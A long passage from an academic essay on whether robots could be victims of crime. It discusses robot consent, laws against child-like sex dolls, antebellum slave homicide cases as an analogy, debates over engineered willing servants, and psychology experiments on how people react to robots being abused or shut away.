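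He assumes throughout that the robot has no moral status and can't be a victim. If it could be, he says, the case for criminalisation would be "much more straightforward". He also sets aside any effect on how the user treats people, to see whether there would still be a reason to punish the user.

For the first premise he relies on two versions of legal moralism, which he says he is borrowing more than defending. Steven Wall thinks the law may protect people's moral character, because good character is part of a good life. Antony Duff thinks the law may condemn "public wrongs", which are wrongs that call for a response from the whole community. A man who uses such a robot therefore mainly damages himself on Wall's version and wrongs the public on Duff's.

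Danaher supports the second premise with an argument from Stephanie Patridge, a philosopher who writes about video games. She argues that some images, such as a racist caricature of a black man as an ape, have a social meaning that no decent person could reasonably deny. Someone who laughs at such an image either shares its racist attitude or is badly insensitive to it. Danaher thinks the same is true of a man who enjoys simulating rape with a robot. He thinks the inference is safer with a robot than with a game, because the man acts with his own body rather than through a character on a screen. He also cites an experiment in which people found it very difficult to smash a realistic doll's head against a table, although they knew it was a doll. He infers that people who enjoy such acts with robots either lack this resistance or have worked to overcome it.

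The argument about social meaning is the better of the two, because surgeons also have to overcome a resistance to cutting people open, and this doesn't make them worse people. But Duff's version has a problem, since a man alone in his bedroom communicates nothing to anybody, whereas a newspaper caricature insults people who see it. Danaher can reply that a wrong may concern the public even if the public never witnesses it, as domestic violence does. Domestic violence concerns the public partly because it has a victim, though.

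Danaher calls himself "tentative and sceptical" and claims only that there is a case to answer. He has a lot of sympathy for liberal theories that would reject his first premise, and he would drop the proposal if good evidence showed that the robots reduced real sexual crimes. He thinks prison would probably be disproportionate and prefers fines, therapy or education, perhaps with the law aimed mainly at manufacturers.

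This article is also in some tension with his later view that a robot's behaviour can be enough to give it moral status. He says here that the case for criminalisation gets stronger as the robots become more human-like. But the more convincingly a robot behaves like a person in distress, the closer it comes to having moral status by his later standard, and once it has that status, the law should stop treating the offence as victimless.

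### "The robot did not consent"

Some people object to sex robots because the robot can't consent. This objection comes closest to making the robot a victim, because sex without consent wrongs whoever didn't consent.

Robots can already seem to refuse. Danaher mentions Roxxxy, a commercial sex robot whose makers offered a "personality" that would not appreciate a user's advances. Sparrow points out in *Robots, rape, and representation* that a robot might also refuse as an unplanned by-product of how it responds to a series of stimuli. Roxxxy's refusal is a product feature that the buyer selects, while an unplanned refusal is closer to a fault, and neither shows that the robot objected to anything.

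Eskens explains why a robot's "yes" would mean just as little. Valid consent must be informed and voluntary, and whoever gives it must understand what the act means and what may follow from it. A machine that only produces the right words or gestures meets none of these conditions. But children, animals and unconscious people can't give valid consent either, and that is why sex with them is wrong. This raises the question of why sex with robots, which can't consent either, isn't also wrong.

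The need for consent can't be limited to those able to give it, because that would leave children and animals without protection. Eskens rejects the idea that robots differ because they are artificial, since a woman with an artificial hip doesn't lose any of her right to refuse. Robots' inability to suffer harm isn't enough to set them apart either, because sex with an unconscious person is seriously wrong even if that person never finds out and is no worse off afterwards. Eskens also doesn't think it matters that robots are further than children from being able to consent, because valid consent is either present or absent.

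She concludes that whether we need consent depends on moral status. A child matters for its own sake, so we need its consent, and because we can't get it, we must leave the child alone. In her view, near-future sex robots don't matter for their own sake, so nobody needs their consent, just as nobody thinks we wrong a toaster by using it without consent. The lack of consent therefore doesn't show that a robot is wronged until someone has shown that it has the moral status that makes consent necessary.

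Eskens limits her conclusion to robots that have neither feelings nor capacities such as self-awareness and moral understanding. Frank and Nyholm (2017), in *Robot sex and consent*, ask whether designers could, and should, make humanoid robots that can consent to sex. They give reasons on both sides and discuss whether such a robot would need free will and consciousness. They note that the question would become pressing if the law recognised robots as "electronic persons".

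Electronic personhood alone wouldn't settle whether a robot could consent to sex, because a robot that could own property might still be unable to understand a sexual act. The robot would also have to be free to refuse, and its manufacturer might not want it to be. If someone ignored the refusal of a robot that met both conditions, he could wrong it even if it felt no pain, because he would have overridden a choice that was its to make. This is the strongest case for a sex offence based on a robot's dignity, but it requires a robot very close to Kant's rational agent.

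Danaher suggests that manufacturers might have to build sex robots so that nobody can use one until it has given a clear signal of consent. The signal would be meant to teach men to take women's refusals seriously, and wouldn't mean that the robot had agreed to anything.

### Laws on child-like dolls

Some countries have already passed laws against child-like sex dolls. Since July 2021, it has been a crime in Germany, under section 184l of the Criminal Code, to make, sell, buy or possess a physical reproduction of a child that is designed for sexual use. The maximum penalty is five years in prison for making or selling one and three years for possession. The wording doesn't distinguish between dolls and robots, so it would cover a child-like sex robot too. The German government justified the section on the grounds that using such an object could awaken or strengthen a wish to abuse a real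 child.

Australia made possessing child-like sex dolls a federal crime in 2019, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. Its government argued that the dolls make abuse seem normal, sexualise children and make users more likely to offend against them. Britain has long relied on an 1876 customs statute that bans the import of "indecent or obscene" articles, and in 2017 a judge in Canterbury ruled that a child-like doll was obscene. The British ban is based on public morals, which is closer to Danaher's approach than the German and Australian reasons are.

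The risk to children is a serious reason for a law, but there is little evidence of that risk. Eskens reports that there isn't enough research to show whether dolls and robots increase or reduce the desire to offend against real people, and that few people are willing to take part in such studies. The closest comparison is research on people who possess images of child abuse, which Danaher describes as having mixed findings. A legislature might reasonably decide not to wait for proof, because a mistake could harm children. It should then be ready to change the law if later evidence suggests that dolls and robots don't increase the risk.

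None of these reasons depends on the doll being a victim. Rick Brown and Jane Shelling, who studied the issue for the Australian Institute of Criminology in 2019, came closest to mentioning a doll's inner life. They suggested that using a doll might blunt a person's sense of the harm that abuse causes, because a doll gives no emotional feedback. In the United States, a bill that passed the House of Representatives in 2018 but never became law covered robots as well as dolls. Its findings mentioned the robots' "personalities", but the concern was that buyers could customise them to resemble actual children. If someone customised a robot to resemble a particular child, there would be a strong case that he had violated that child's dignity.

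The German offence would also be an odd way to protect a doll. A man who never takes the doll out of its box commits the same possession offence as a man who uses it, even though keeping it there protects it from damage. A court that convicts him confiscates the doll as an illegal object. By contrast, Article 24 of the Swiss Animal Welfare Act allows officials to take a neglected animal away and house it somewhere suitable at the keeper's expense.

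## What does the comparison with slavery show?

Hörnle asks whether debates about slavery might re-emerge as robots become more like people. In the slave states of the American South, legislators and judges had to decide whether a killing could be murder when the law treated the victim as property.

### Killing a person whom the law treated as property

One early answer relied on the owner's self-interest. Morris's *Southern Slavery and the Law, 1619-1860* describes a Virginia act of 1669 about the "casuall killing of slaves". Under the act, a master committed no felony if an enslaved person resisted him and died from the punishment, because the legislators presumed that nobody would destroy "his own estate" out of malice.

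North Carolina went further in 1774 and made it a crime to kill an enslaved person wilfully and maliciously. For a first offence, the killer went to prison for a year. According to Morris, he also had to pay the owner the victim's value, unless he was the owner. Only a second conviction counted as murder and carried the death penalty. The penalty for a first killing looks a lot like the one for destroying another person's robot today, which might be a limited prison term and compensation for the owner.

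In 1791 the state's legislators called this difference in punishment "disgraceful to humanity", since the victim was "equally an human creature, but merely of a different complexion". *The North Carolina Slave Homicide Act, 1791* made even a first killing murder, with the same punishment as for killing a free man. But the act did not apply if the state had outlawed the victim, if he was resisting his owner, or if he died "under moderate correction".

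The last exception seems to imply that a moderate punishment could kill. Tushnet (1975), in *The American Law of Slavery, 1810-1860*, more charitably thinks the legislators may have wanted to excuse an owner whose victim had an unusual weakness, such as haemophilia, and died of a punishment that most people would survive. Even on that reading, an owner who had beaten someone to death had good reason to call the beating moderate.

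In *State v. Boon* (1801), Judge Hall thought the act too uncertain to justify any punishment, because the punishment for killing a free man could be anything from death to nothing, depending on the circumstances. He also doubted that killing a slave was a crime under the common law, the judge-made law that North Carolina had inherited from England. One of his reasons was that the owner could sue the killer for damages. If the state hanged the killer first, the owner would lose that claim, and Hall couldn't believe that the legislature had intended this.

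Hall's view did not last. In *State v. Scott* (1820), the court held that a later act gave an enslaved person "the character of a human being" as far as his life was concerned, so killing him with malice was murder.

The Mississippi Supreme Court reached a similar result in *State v. Jones* (1821) without relying on such a statute. Judge Clarke wrote that enslaved people were chattels, or movable property, in some respects but men in others. He noted that the state executed enslaved people for murder and asked, "can a mere chattel commit murder"? Tushnet points out that this argument is weaker than it looks, because a legislature might punish enslaved people just to keep them under control. Clarke's better argument started from the common law, which defined murder as the killing of a "reasonable creature". Killing someone who was insane and could not reason was still murder, so he concluded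 that the phrase meant a human being.

In the Supreme Court of North Carolina's *State v. Reed* (1823), Judge Henderson considered the argument that only the owner had any interest in how an enslaved person died, as with the death of a horse. He answered that the master had an absolute right to the enslaved person's labour and to the means of enforcing it, but didn't need a power of life and death to enjoy that labour, so protecting life remained a matter for the law. Henderson also noted that if killing an enslaved person wasn't murder, it was no crime at common law, even when the killer was a passing vagabond.

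Six years later, the same court showed how little protection this left to the living. Lydia, an enslaved woman, belonged to Elizabeth Jones, an orphaned minor. Jones's guardian had hired Lydia out to John Mann for a year. When Mann began to punish Lydia for a small offence, she ran, and he shot and wounded her. The trial judge told the jury that cruel and disproportionate punishment was a crime because Mann had only a limited property right in Lydia, and the jury convicted him of battery.

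In *State v. Mann* (1829), reprinted by NC Anchor, Judge Thomas Ruffin overturned the conviction. He held that neither an owner nor a hirer could be guilty of battery against an enslaved person unless a statute said otherwise, though a stranger who attacked Lydia would still have committed a crime. He argued that nobody would willingly spend a lifetime working for another's profit, so only "uncontrolled authority over the body" could make an enslaved person obey. The master's power therefore "must be absolute", he wrote, though he admitted that everyone must reject this as a moral principle. Mann, the hirer, might still have owed damages to Jones, her owner, if the wound had permanently reduced Lydia's value.

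Ruffin thought enslaved people had other protection, including the owner's financial interest in keeping them healthy. Virginia's legislators had relied on the same idea in 1669. That interest offers little protection to someone whose price has fallen with age, or whose owner is angry enough to ignore the financial loss.

Ruffin did set a limit in *State v. Hoover* (1839), where he wrote that a master could decide how severely to punish but must not kill. The court upheld a master's conviction for murdering a person he owned. In an 1855 case that reached the Supreme Court of North Carolina, the trial judge gave the jury much the same rule, but added that a master who killed an enslaved person while punishing him was guilty of nothing if the master hadn't meant to kill and hadn't used a weapon likely to do so.

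These cases show that property status doesn't rule out protection as a victim. Judges who accepted slavery could still hold that killing an enslaved person was murder, even when the killer was the owner. So the fact that somebody owns a robot isn't enough to show that it can't be a victim.

### A law without witnesses

These laws seem to have protected few people in practice. Morris quotes Frederick Douglass, who had been enslaved in Maryland, as writing that neither the courts nor the community in Talbot County treated killing a slave as a crime. William Goodell, an abolitionist, could not find any case in which an owner was prosecuted for murdering a person he enslaved. Such prosecutions did happen, but they were rare. Colonial Virginia held only one full trial of an owner for such a killing before 1775.

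In 1849 Thomas Chaplin, a South Carolina slaveholder, sat on an inquest into the death of Roger, a disabled man. Roger's master had shackled him in an open outhouse in freezing weather, with wet clothes and a chain around his neck, and Roger was dead by the next morning. The jury found that he had slipped and choked on the chain. Chaplin wrote in his diary that it was murder, but nobody brought charges.

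Fede's *Homicide Justified* describes a case that did reach a jury. In 1847 a court in Charleston, South Carolina, tried Eliza Rowand for murdering Maria, a 52-year-old enslaved woman. A coroner's jury had found that Richard, another enslaved person, had struck Maria on the head on Rowand's orders. The law looked severe. Since 1821 even an owner could face the death penalty for murdering an enslaved person, and under a much older rule, the person in charge was presumed guilty when an enslaved person died under her control.

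But if no other white person had been present, Rowand could swear in writing that she was innocent, and the state then needed two witnesses to prove its case. Enslaved people could not testify against whites. Rowand swore that nobody had struck Maria in the room where she died. The prosecution had doctors who had examined the body but no eyewitness who was allowed to testify, and it couldn't cross-examine Rowand about her statement. The judge disliked the rule about the oath but applied it and recommended an acquittal, and the jury acquitted her within half an hour.

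A lower court had already tried and acquitted Richard. Enslaved witnesses could testify against him because he was enslaved too, but they could not testify against the woman who may have given the order. A Charleston newspaper nevertheless said the case proved that the law protected enslaved people just as it protected whites, except in "the character of the evidence" needed to convict, which was a very large exception.

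Tushnet warns against concluding that the protective laws were always useless. Overseers and neighbours sometimes saw what owners did, and in an 1848 South Carolina case a court penalised a master, on an overseer's evidence, for failing to feed and clothe enslaved people properly. To know how often this could have happened, we would need to know how often white people witnessed abuse. But a witness also had to be willing to speak against a neighbour. Chaplin, who had seen Roger's body, apparently only wrote in his diary.

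Robots raise a different problem of evidence. At Rowand's trial, nobody doubted that Maria could suffer, but the court refused to hear people who might have known what happened to her. Many robots record what happens around them, as the security robot in Hayward did, so a court could often see who struck a robot unless the owner, who may be the suspect, had deleted the recording. But even with a clear video of the beating, the court might not know whether the robot could suffer.

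### Where the comparison breaks down

Enslaved people were human beings, and those who enslaved them denied them the status that humans have. It is an open question whether any robot has a status that someone could deny.

Henderson remarked in *State v. Reed* that he supposed nobody denied that a slave was a human being. The judges in these cases disagreed about what followed from this in law. With robots, even the facts about what they are remain in doubt. Taken literally, the old cases even count against protecting robots, since Clarke and Henderson both thought that murder law protected enslaved people because they were human.

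People were once confident that slavery was acceptable, even though slaveholders had evidence to the contrary. They lived with people who told them what they wanted and ran away when they could, but they had strong financial reasons to ignore this. That history is a good reason to distrust a robot company that assures us its products feel nothing, but it doesn't make it any more likely that the robots feel something.

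The comparison can also demean enslaved people and their descendants. Slavery's defenders classed human beings with livestock and tools, and someone who compares enslaved people with household machines groups them with tools again, even if he only means to raise the status of the machines. He also uses the suffering of people like Maria and Roger to argue for something that may be unable to suffer at all. Their descendants could reasonably resent hearing this history told as an early stage in the liberation of robots.

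One possible reply is that comparing two laws is different from comparing their victims. This reply seems right when the question is only whether property can be a victim, because the history shows how judges applied the idea of ownership. It is a much weaker defence of calling today's robots "slaves", since the word adds nothing that "property" doesn't already cover.

### Servants that people own

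The computer scientist Joanna Bryson used the word for the opposite purpose, to stop people from thinking of robots as persons. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argued that people should build, sell and legally treat robots as slaves, by which she meant "servants you own". She argued that having servants is useful as long as nobody is dehumanised, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person.

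Bryson had noticed that people were quick to feel obligations to machines. In the 1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that did not work at all, and well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested that we err on the side of caution, because the harm of trivialising a sentient being is too great. Bryson replied that being too generous to machines also does harm. People have limited time for friendships and may spend it on a machine they can switch off when bored. Armies and companies may blame the robot for what they have done with it. She also thought that calling a machine human devalues real humans, much as Richardson fears that rights for machines would.

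On Bryson's account, someone can abuse a robot only in the way he can abuse a piano, by damaging it wastefully. An engineer might sensibly program a robot to report ill treatment and avoid the person responsible until its owner has been told, unless that person is the owner. But the robot needn't suffer to do this. Bryson would therefore see no reason for the law to protect robots directly. She notes that we disapprove of someone who destroys a rare car with a sledgehammer, but that no law forbids it.

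Bryson thinks owners should have no obligations to robots, so the people who make robots must build ones to which nobody owes anything. They should continuously back up a robot's memory elsewhere and mass-produce its body, so that nobody hesitates over whether to save a person or a robot from a fire. She would also avoid human-like bodies where possible.

This is sensible advice for most robots, but a backup only solves the problem of death. If a robot could feel pain, a copy of its memory wouldn't make a blow hurt less. Bryson thought a suffering robot was unlikely to be technically possible and saw no reason to build one, but someone might build one by accident and never know.

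Bryson later stopped using the line in her talks. In a blog post, she explains that she had assumed everyone agreed humans can't be slaves, so she expected "slave" to make it obvious that robots weren't human. She then realised that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history. She also recalls an argument with a futurist who thought the word too demeaning for a sentient *robot*.

Her vocabulary changed more than her view of robots. She agrees that we shouldn't own a moral subject. But she thinks that, given how politics and economics work, we will own whatever we manufacture, so she concludes that we shouldn't manufacture moral subjects.

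### Roman slaves as a model

Some lawyers have proposed a more technical use of the comparison, based on Roman law. A Roman slave was property but could do business for his master, often with a fund called a *peculium*. If the business went badly, a creditor could generally recover no more from the master than the fund was worth. If a slave injured someone, the master could either pay or hand the slave over. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo and others have suggested giving robots a similar fund, so that someone who makes a contract with a robot or is injured by one can get paid.

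The philosopher David Gunkel thinks that modelling the treatment of robots on slavery creates more problems than it solves. He sees the attraction, because the law sorts everything into persons and things, robots that respond to people fit neither category well, and the Roman slave was somehow both.

One problem with the Roman model is that it was built to serve masters and the people who traded with them. The *peculium* protected creditors and limited the master's losses. Under the *lex Aquilia*, a Roman statute on damage to property, someone who wrongfully killed another man's slave owed the owner the slave's highest value in the past year, and the same rule applied to cattle. Later emperors restricted what masters could do to their own slaves. A lawyer who borrows the *peculium* for robots without those restrictions leaves out the rules that protected slaves.

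Lawyers have also relied on Roman slave law before. In Mississippi, Jones's lawyers used it to argue that killing an enslaved person wasn't murder. Judge Clarke replied that the Roman power of life and death over slaves had never extended to Mississippi. In *State v. Reed*, Judge Henderson likewise refused to rely on Roman law.

None of this shows that a fund to compensate people injured by robots is a bad idea. Compulsory car insurance does a similar job, and nobody needs to compare cars to slaves to justify it. Lawmakers can set up a fund and leave the question of what people owe robots to a separate debate.

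### Robots that want to serve

Bryson assumes that good design can keep robots from mattering morally. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, the philosopher Stephen Petersen (2007) imagines robots that do matter. They are persons, as intelligent as we are, and are designed to want to do jobs we dislike. He thinks it would be permissible to build them and let them work.

Petersen doesn't defend slavery, which he thinks requires forcing someone to work against their will. A robot that finds the look and smell of clean laundry intensely rewarding could want to do the washing. Liking laundry that much would be odd in a human, but Petersen points out that wanting tea, which is dried leaves boiled in water, is fairly odd too. He compares such a robot to a retriever, which people bred to love fetching. Throwing a stick for a retriever doesn't wrong it, and making the dog smarter wouldn't obviously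 change that.

The usual objection is that the same argument would justify engineering *humans* who love menial work, like the lower castes in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Petersen agrees that this seems wrong but finds it surprisingly hard to say why. One possible reason is that it diverts people from how humans are meant to live, but there is no natural way for a robot to live. Another is that it replaces a richer life with a poorer one. Turning an existing philosopher into a launderer would do that, but a company that builds a laundry robot from scratch doesn't deprive anyone of a richer life. It adds a contented creature to the world, and it is hard to explain why that makes the world worse.

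Adam Bales, another philosopher, thinks that the wrong lies in how such a being comes to want what it wants. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, discusses AI systems with or without bodies and grants his opponents nearly everything they could ask for. The servants he imagines are happy, nobody forces them to stay and nobody need own them. His argument, simplified a little, is this:

1. To be autonomous is to govern oneself, and this depends partly on how one came by one's desires and on how one stands towards others.
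2. A being doesn't govern itself if all its desires lead back to what someone else wants.
3. Nor does it govern itself if its maker chose its desires to suit himself and left it practically unable to give them up.
4. A willing servant would be in this position.
5. So making one impairs its autonomy, which gives us a strong reason not to do it.

For step 2, Bales borrows the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who is utterly devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he prefers and invites the guests he wants. She seems to have lost respect for herself as someone who matters. Even she would have some desires of her own, while an AI servant would have none. To illustrate the role of personal history in step 1, he uses Alfred Mele's story of a dean who hypnotises an easy-going student into working as hard as her classmate. Both students now want the same things, but only the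 classmate came to want them in the right way.

Bales also answers the comparison with retrievers by pointing out that a labrador has many desires that have nothing to do with us, and that it often wants to fetch for longer than we want to throw.

Petersen could reply that the servant has no complaint, since the alternative was probably not to exist. Bales says an act can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. For example, a husband may wrong his wife by changing her restaurant order while she is away from the table, even if the new meal does her no harm. Bales also cites a case by Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery. This is wrong even if the child's life is better than no life.

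These replies refute the general principle that an act can't be wrong unless it makes someone worse off, but they are less convincing about the happy robot. The wife already had a preference, and her husband overrode it. The child in Kavka's case will be owned and forced to work, which are the features that Bales set aside. Bales's argument seems strongest against a robot that wants only to obey, and weaker against one that simply loves clean sheets, because that desire doesn't have to be about anyone else. Bales thinks much of his argument still applies, since the makers chose the desire for their own benefit. He also allows that an AI could serve people to some extent and keep its autonomy, if it had a wide range of desires and could give many of them up. Petersen, too, ends by warning that people who stand to gain from robot servants have a strong incentive to talk themselves into approving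 of them.

### A robot that enjoys housework

Suppose we somehow know that a household robot can feel pleasure and pain, and that it is about as intelligent as we are. A company designs it to enjoy housework and sells it to a family. It irons happily for three years, then decides that it would rather spend its days in the park. The father threatens to switch it off if it leaves. When that fails, he resets its software so that it loves ironing again. His teenage son has also been burning the robot with the iron for fun.

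Bryson would say that the company should never have built it. Since we shouldn't own moral subjects, the sale was wrong too. She says little about what the family should do afterwards, because her advice is meant to stop anyone from ending up in that position.

Petersen would not object to the company building the robot or to the three years of ironing. He might even object if the family had kept it away from the laundry for no reason. But he is strongly inclined to think that persons can't be owned. The family could pay the company to create the robot, as parents pay an obstetrician, but the robot would have to be free to leave, because forcing it to stay would be slavery. The reset would also plainly be wrong, because the father would be giving servile desires to someone who already existed and didn't want them.

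Bales would object to an earlier step, when the company gave the robot its desires. The company might have avoided the wrong by giving the robot other interests from the start, and the robot's later wish to go to the park suggests that it had at least some capacity to change. Bales explicitly leaves aside how people should treat such beings once they exist, but he would presumably condemn the father's reset, since it seems to closely resemble the dean's hypnosis.

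Gunkel would presumably refuse to call the robot a slave or to accept that ownership alone determines what the family may do with it. On his relational account, what they owe the robot would depend on how they relate to it, so it is unclear how far he could defend it if they regarded it only as an ironing machine.

If the robot were only as intelligent as a dog, these answers would change. Petersen thinks it is fine to keep a retriever, and Bales says that respecting a labrador's autonomy requires much less than respecting a human's. But the son's cruelty would be wrong at either level of intelligence, because a robot that feels burns is hurt by them whether or not it loves ironing and no matter who owns it.

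### Ownership, labour and violence

Criminal law already separates these wrongs. In England, the Modern Slavery Act 2015 makes it an offence to hold another person in slavery or servitude, or to make them perform forced or compulsory labour. Assault is a different offence, and a free person can be its victim. A robot isn't a "person" under the 2015 Act, so a legislature would have to decide separately whether to extend each kind of offence.

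Extending the law on slavery to robots would be drastic. The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery by the exercise of powers that go with ownership, and almost every household robot has an owner. If a legislature applied that definition to robots, buying or leasing one could be a crime even if the buyer treated it well. Such a law would make sense only for robots that had something like a human's claim to run their own life.

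Forced labour raises the question that divides Petersen and Bales. The Forced Labour Convention of 1930 covers work that someone does under the threat of a penalty and hasn't offered to do voluntarily. A robot that loves ironing is under no threat, although the robot in the example comes under one when the father threatens to switch it off. It is harder to say whether a robot volunteered if its makers chose what it would want. Under the 2015 Act, English law can treat a person as a victim of slavery or forced labour even if he consented. That rule was written for people who had been deceived, threatened or worn down, and it would need a new justification for a robot that nobody had treated this way.

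An offence of violence requires only that its victim have an interest in not being hurt, which even a robot with no wish to run its own life might have. Henderson's division in *State v. Reed* was monstrous when he applied it to human beings, who should never have been anyone's property, but we accept a similar division for animals. A farmer may own a horse and make it work, but he may not torture it. If lawmakers had good evidence that some robots could suffer, they could forbid cruelty to them without first abolishing robot ownership or deciding whether a robot can be a willing servant.

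But they would have to decide whether the offence applied to owners. Ruffin exempted masters because he thought slaves' labour depended on force. That reason doesn't apply to robots, since a robot irons because of its software and beating it gets no more work out of it. The nearest thing to "moderate correction" would be a reset or retraining. This is ordinary maintenance for today's robots, but it could be worse than a beating for a robot with a will of its own, and a law that banned only violence would still allow the father to do it.

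## Which features of robots make people grant or refuse them protection?

A legislature could ban cruelty to robots and still let people own them, but it is unlikely to do so unless many voters care what happens to robots. In *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, Hörnle predicts that humans are unlikely to treat robots as equals, however intelligent the robots are, while robots still differ from them in body, social competence and emotional expressivity. She cites no experiments for this, and her example of a truly humanoid robot comes from Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me*.

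Psychologists have tested most of the features she mentions, but have measured several different reactions. Someone who watches a man kick a robot may feel sorry for it, or think he is doing something wrong, and still see no need for a law. Experiments on sympathy are therefore weak evidence about what people would vote for.

### Bodies

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, compared reactions to the abuse of three robots. They recruited 201 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and randomly assigned each of them a video of about 35 seconds. In one video, a person broke the legs of a six-legged "spider" one by one. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot so that it kept falling over. The last showed people hitting, shoving and taunting a robot made by Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer. (*Whether We Care, How We Reason*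 also had 201 participants and a spider that lost its legs, so it probably reports the same experiment and shouldn't count as separate evidence.)

In the main results, participants rated their own anger at 3.04 on average after the spider video, 4.19 after the two-legged robot and 4.12 after the Unitree. Both differences from the spider were statistically significant. For guilt, the averages were 2.70, 3.46 and 3.15. Yang and colleagues say that both other robots made people feel significantly guiltier than the spider did, but their detailed comparison supports this only for the two-legged robot.

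They also looked for an "uncanny valley", the dip in comfort that many people are supposed to feel when a machine looks nearly but not quite human. Participants found the two-legged robot the creepiest, yet they were as angry on its behalf as on the Unitree's. Software that analysed their faces through webcams also detected more brief flashes of anger for it than for either of the other robots. If these results hold, people can mind someone hurting a robot even when it looks neither completely human nor pleasant.

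It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the robots' bodies, because the people in the videos also did different things to each robot. Watching a robot get knocked down repeatedly may be more upsetting than watching one be dismantled. It is also unclear what the third group saw. Yang and colleagues describe the Unitree as a full humanoid with an expressive face in their methods, but as four-legged and animal-like in their results. Participants rated it only slightly more human than the two-legged robot, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

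Participants also wrote about whether the law should protect robots. After the spider video, many thought property law was enough. People who saw the two-legged robot more often said that special laws might become necessary later, and that manufacturers and governments would share responsibility. The Unitree divided people most. One participant wanted "criminal action" against its attackers, while another asked, "You wouldn't give protection to a toaster, would you?" Yang and colleagues report these answers as themes without counting how many people held each view, so their results can't show that a more lifelike body increases support for a law.

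### Separating one feature from another

A conjoint experiment separates the effects of individual features when robots differ in several ways at once. Market researchers use the method to find out, for instance, how much phone buyers care about the battery compared with the camera. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) used it in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* to study moral judgements about AIs with and without bodies. They recruited 1,163 participants in the United States through Prolific.

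1. The researchers chose 11 features and gave each of them a few levels. An AI's body, for example, could be human-like, robot-like or absent.
2. Each participant read descriptions of two AIs side by side, with the levels drawn at random, and picked the one that it would be more morally wrong to harm.
3. Each participant did this 13 times with new pairs. To keep the task manageable, the descriptions covered only seven of the 11 features, and a participant saw the same seven every time.
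4. The researchers then compared how often people picked AIs with a given feature and how often they picked AIs without it.

Participants judged 30,238 descriptions of AIs. Because the level of each feature was drawn at random, the AIs with human-like bodies were on average no cleverer, kinder or more emotional than those with no body. Participants picked the AIs with human-like bodies 15.9 percentage points more often, so the body must be the reason.

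| Feature of the AI | Compared with | Rise in the chance of being picked (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements to a great extent | Not at all | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent | Not at all | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions to a great extent | Not at all | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans to a great extent | Not at all | 17.6 |
| Human-like body | No body | 15.9 |
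| Tries to avoid damage to a great extent | Not at all | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language to a great extent | Not at all | 11.3 |
| Behaves autonomously to a great extent | Not at all | 10.6 |
| Runs a very complex program | Not at all complex | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence to a great extent | Somewhat | 8.4 |
| Robot-like body | No body | 6.6 |

An AI meant for companionship also did 8 to 12 points better than one meant for business, entertainment or scientific experiments.

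These results support Hörnle's choice of features. Emotional expression had one of the two largest effects. Recognising emotions and cooperating, which together come close to her idea of social competence, mattered about as much as a human-like body. But acting on moral judgements, which scored highest, isn't on her list. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a threat and will care about one only if it seems to mean well. Trying to avoid damage scored much lower, although it seems a better sign than good manners that a robot has something at stake.

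Intelligence had a larger effect than its place in the table suggests, because the researchers compared only "somewhat" and "to a great extent". They left out an AI with no intelligence at all because it would make little sense. Going from "somewhat" to "to a great extent" added 12.0 points for expressing emotions and 7.7 for cooperating, and the gain for intelligence was about the same as for cooperating. Earlier experiments that Ladak and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, people were less destructive towards a more intelligent robot, but in another, a robot's ability to think and reflect made no difference to how much people cared about it.

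This doesn't refute Hörnle's prediction about intelligence, because she was writing about machines with great cognitive abilities and little else in common with us. The 8.4 points are an average over AIs that often also had bodies, emotions or good intentions. Testing her prediction would require looking separately at highly intelligent machines with none of these.

A forced choice also can't measure how much people care, because someone who thinks it's all right to smash either AI still has to pick one. The experiment shows which AI people would protect first, but not whether they would protect any, and none of its questions were about law. Participants also judged only short descriptions. Ladak and colleagues point out that people regularly say they value privacy and then give it away online, so answers about imaginary AIs may not predict what anyone would do for a real one.

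### Robovie in the closet

Some researchers have studied what people think and do after spending time with a robot. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) introduced 90 American children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, to Robovie, a humanoid robot with two arms, a head and wheels. Robovie greeted each child by name, showed the child an aquarium, talked about its interest in coral, asked for help with a ball that was in its way, and asked for a hug.

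After about 15 minutes, while the child and Robovie were playing a guessing game, an experimenter came in and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie said this was unfair because it hadn't finished its turn. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie said that it did matter and that the remark hurt its feelings. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, Robovie said "I'm scared of being in the closet" and asked her not to put it there.

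Another researcher then interviewed the child for 50 minutes, mainly to find out what moral standing the child gave Robovie. Kahn and colleagues counted a child's view that shutting Robovie in the closet was wrong as a moral judgement only if the child also thought it would be wrong in a country where people normally did this, and gave a reason to do with fairness or harm. They set these conditions because a child might also think it wrong to throw out an expensive computer. For comparison, they asked the same questions about putting a person or a broom in a closet.

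Most of the children thought that Robovie had feelings, could be a friend and deserved fair treatment, and that people shouldn't harm it psychologically. But they also thought it was acceptable to buy and sell Robovie, and that it wasn't entitled to wages or a vote. The 15-year-olds were less likely than the younger children to see it as having a mind and some moral standing, although more than half still did. Slightly more than half of the 15-year-olds thought it wrong to lock Robovie away, or to crush it once nobody needed it, but fewer than one in ten objected to owning and selling it.

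The children seem to have given Robovie roughly the status the law gives a horse. This fits Hörnle's prediction and shows that people can want some protection for a robot long before they see it as an equal. However, every child met the same friendly robot and heard the same protest. No comparison group met an unfriendly robot or one that went into the closet without protest, so we can't tell which feature led the children to grant it this status.

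### A robot that begs

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, separated the effects of a robot's friendliness from those of its protest. Their 85 participants, nearly all students in Germany, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With about half of them, Nao behaved socially, telling jokes, saying it was looking forward to its birthday, and claiming to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the rest, it was polite but businesslike and merely confirmed each answer.

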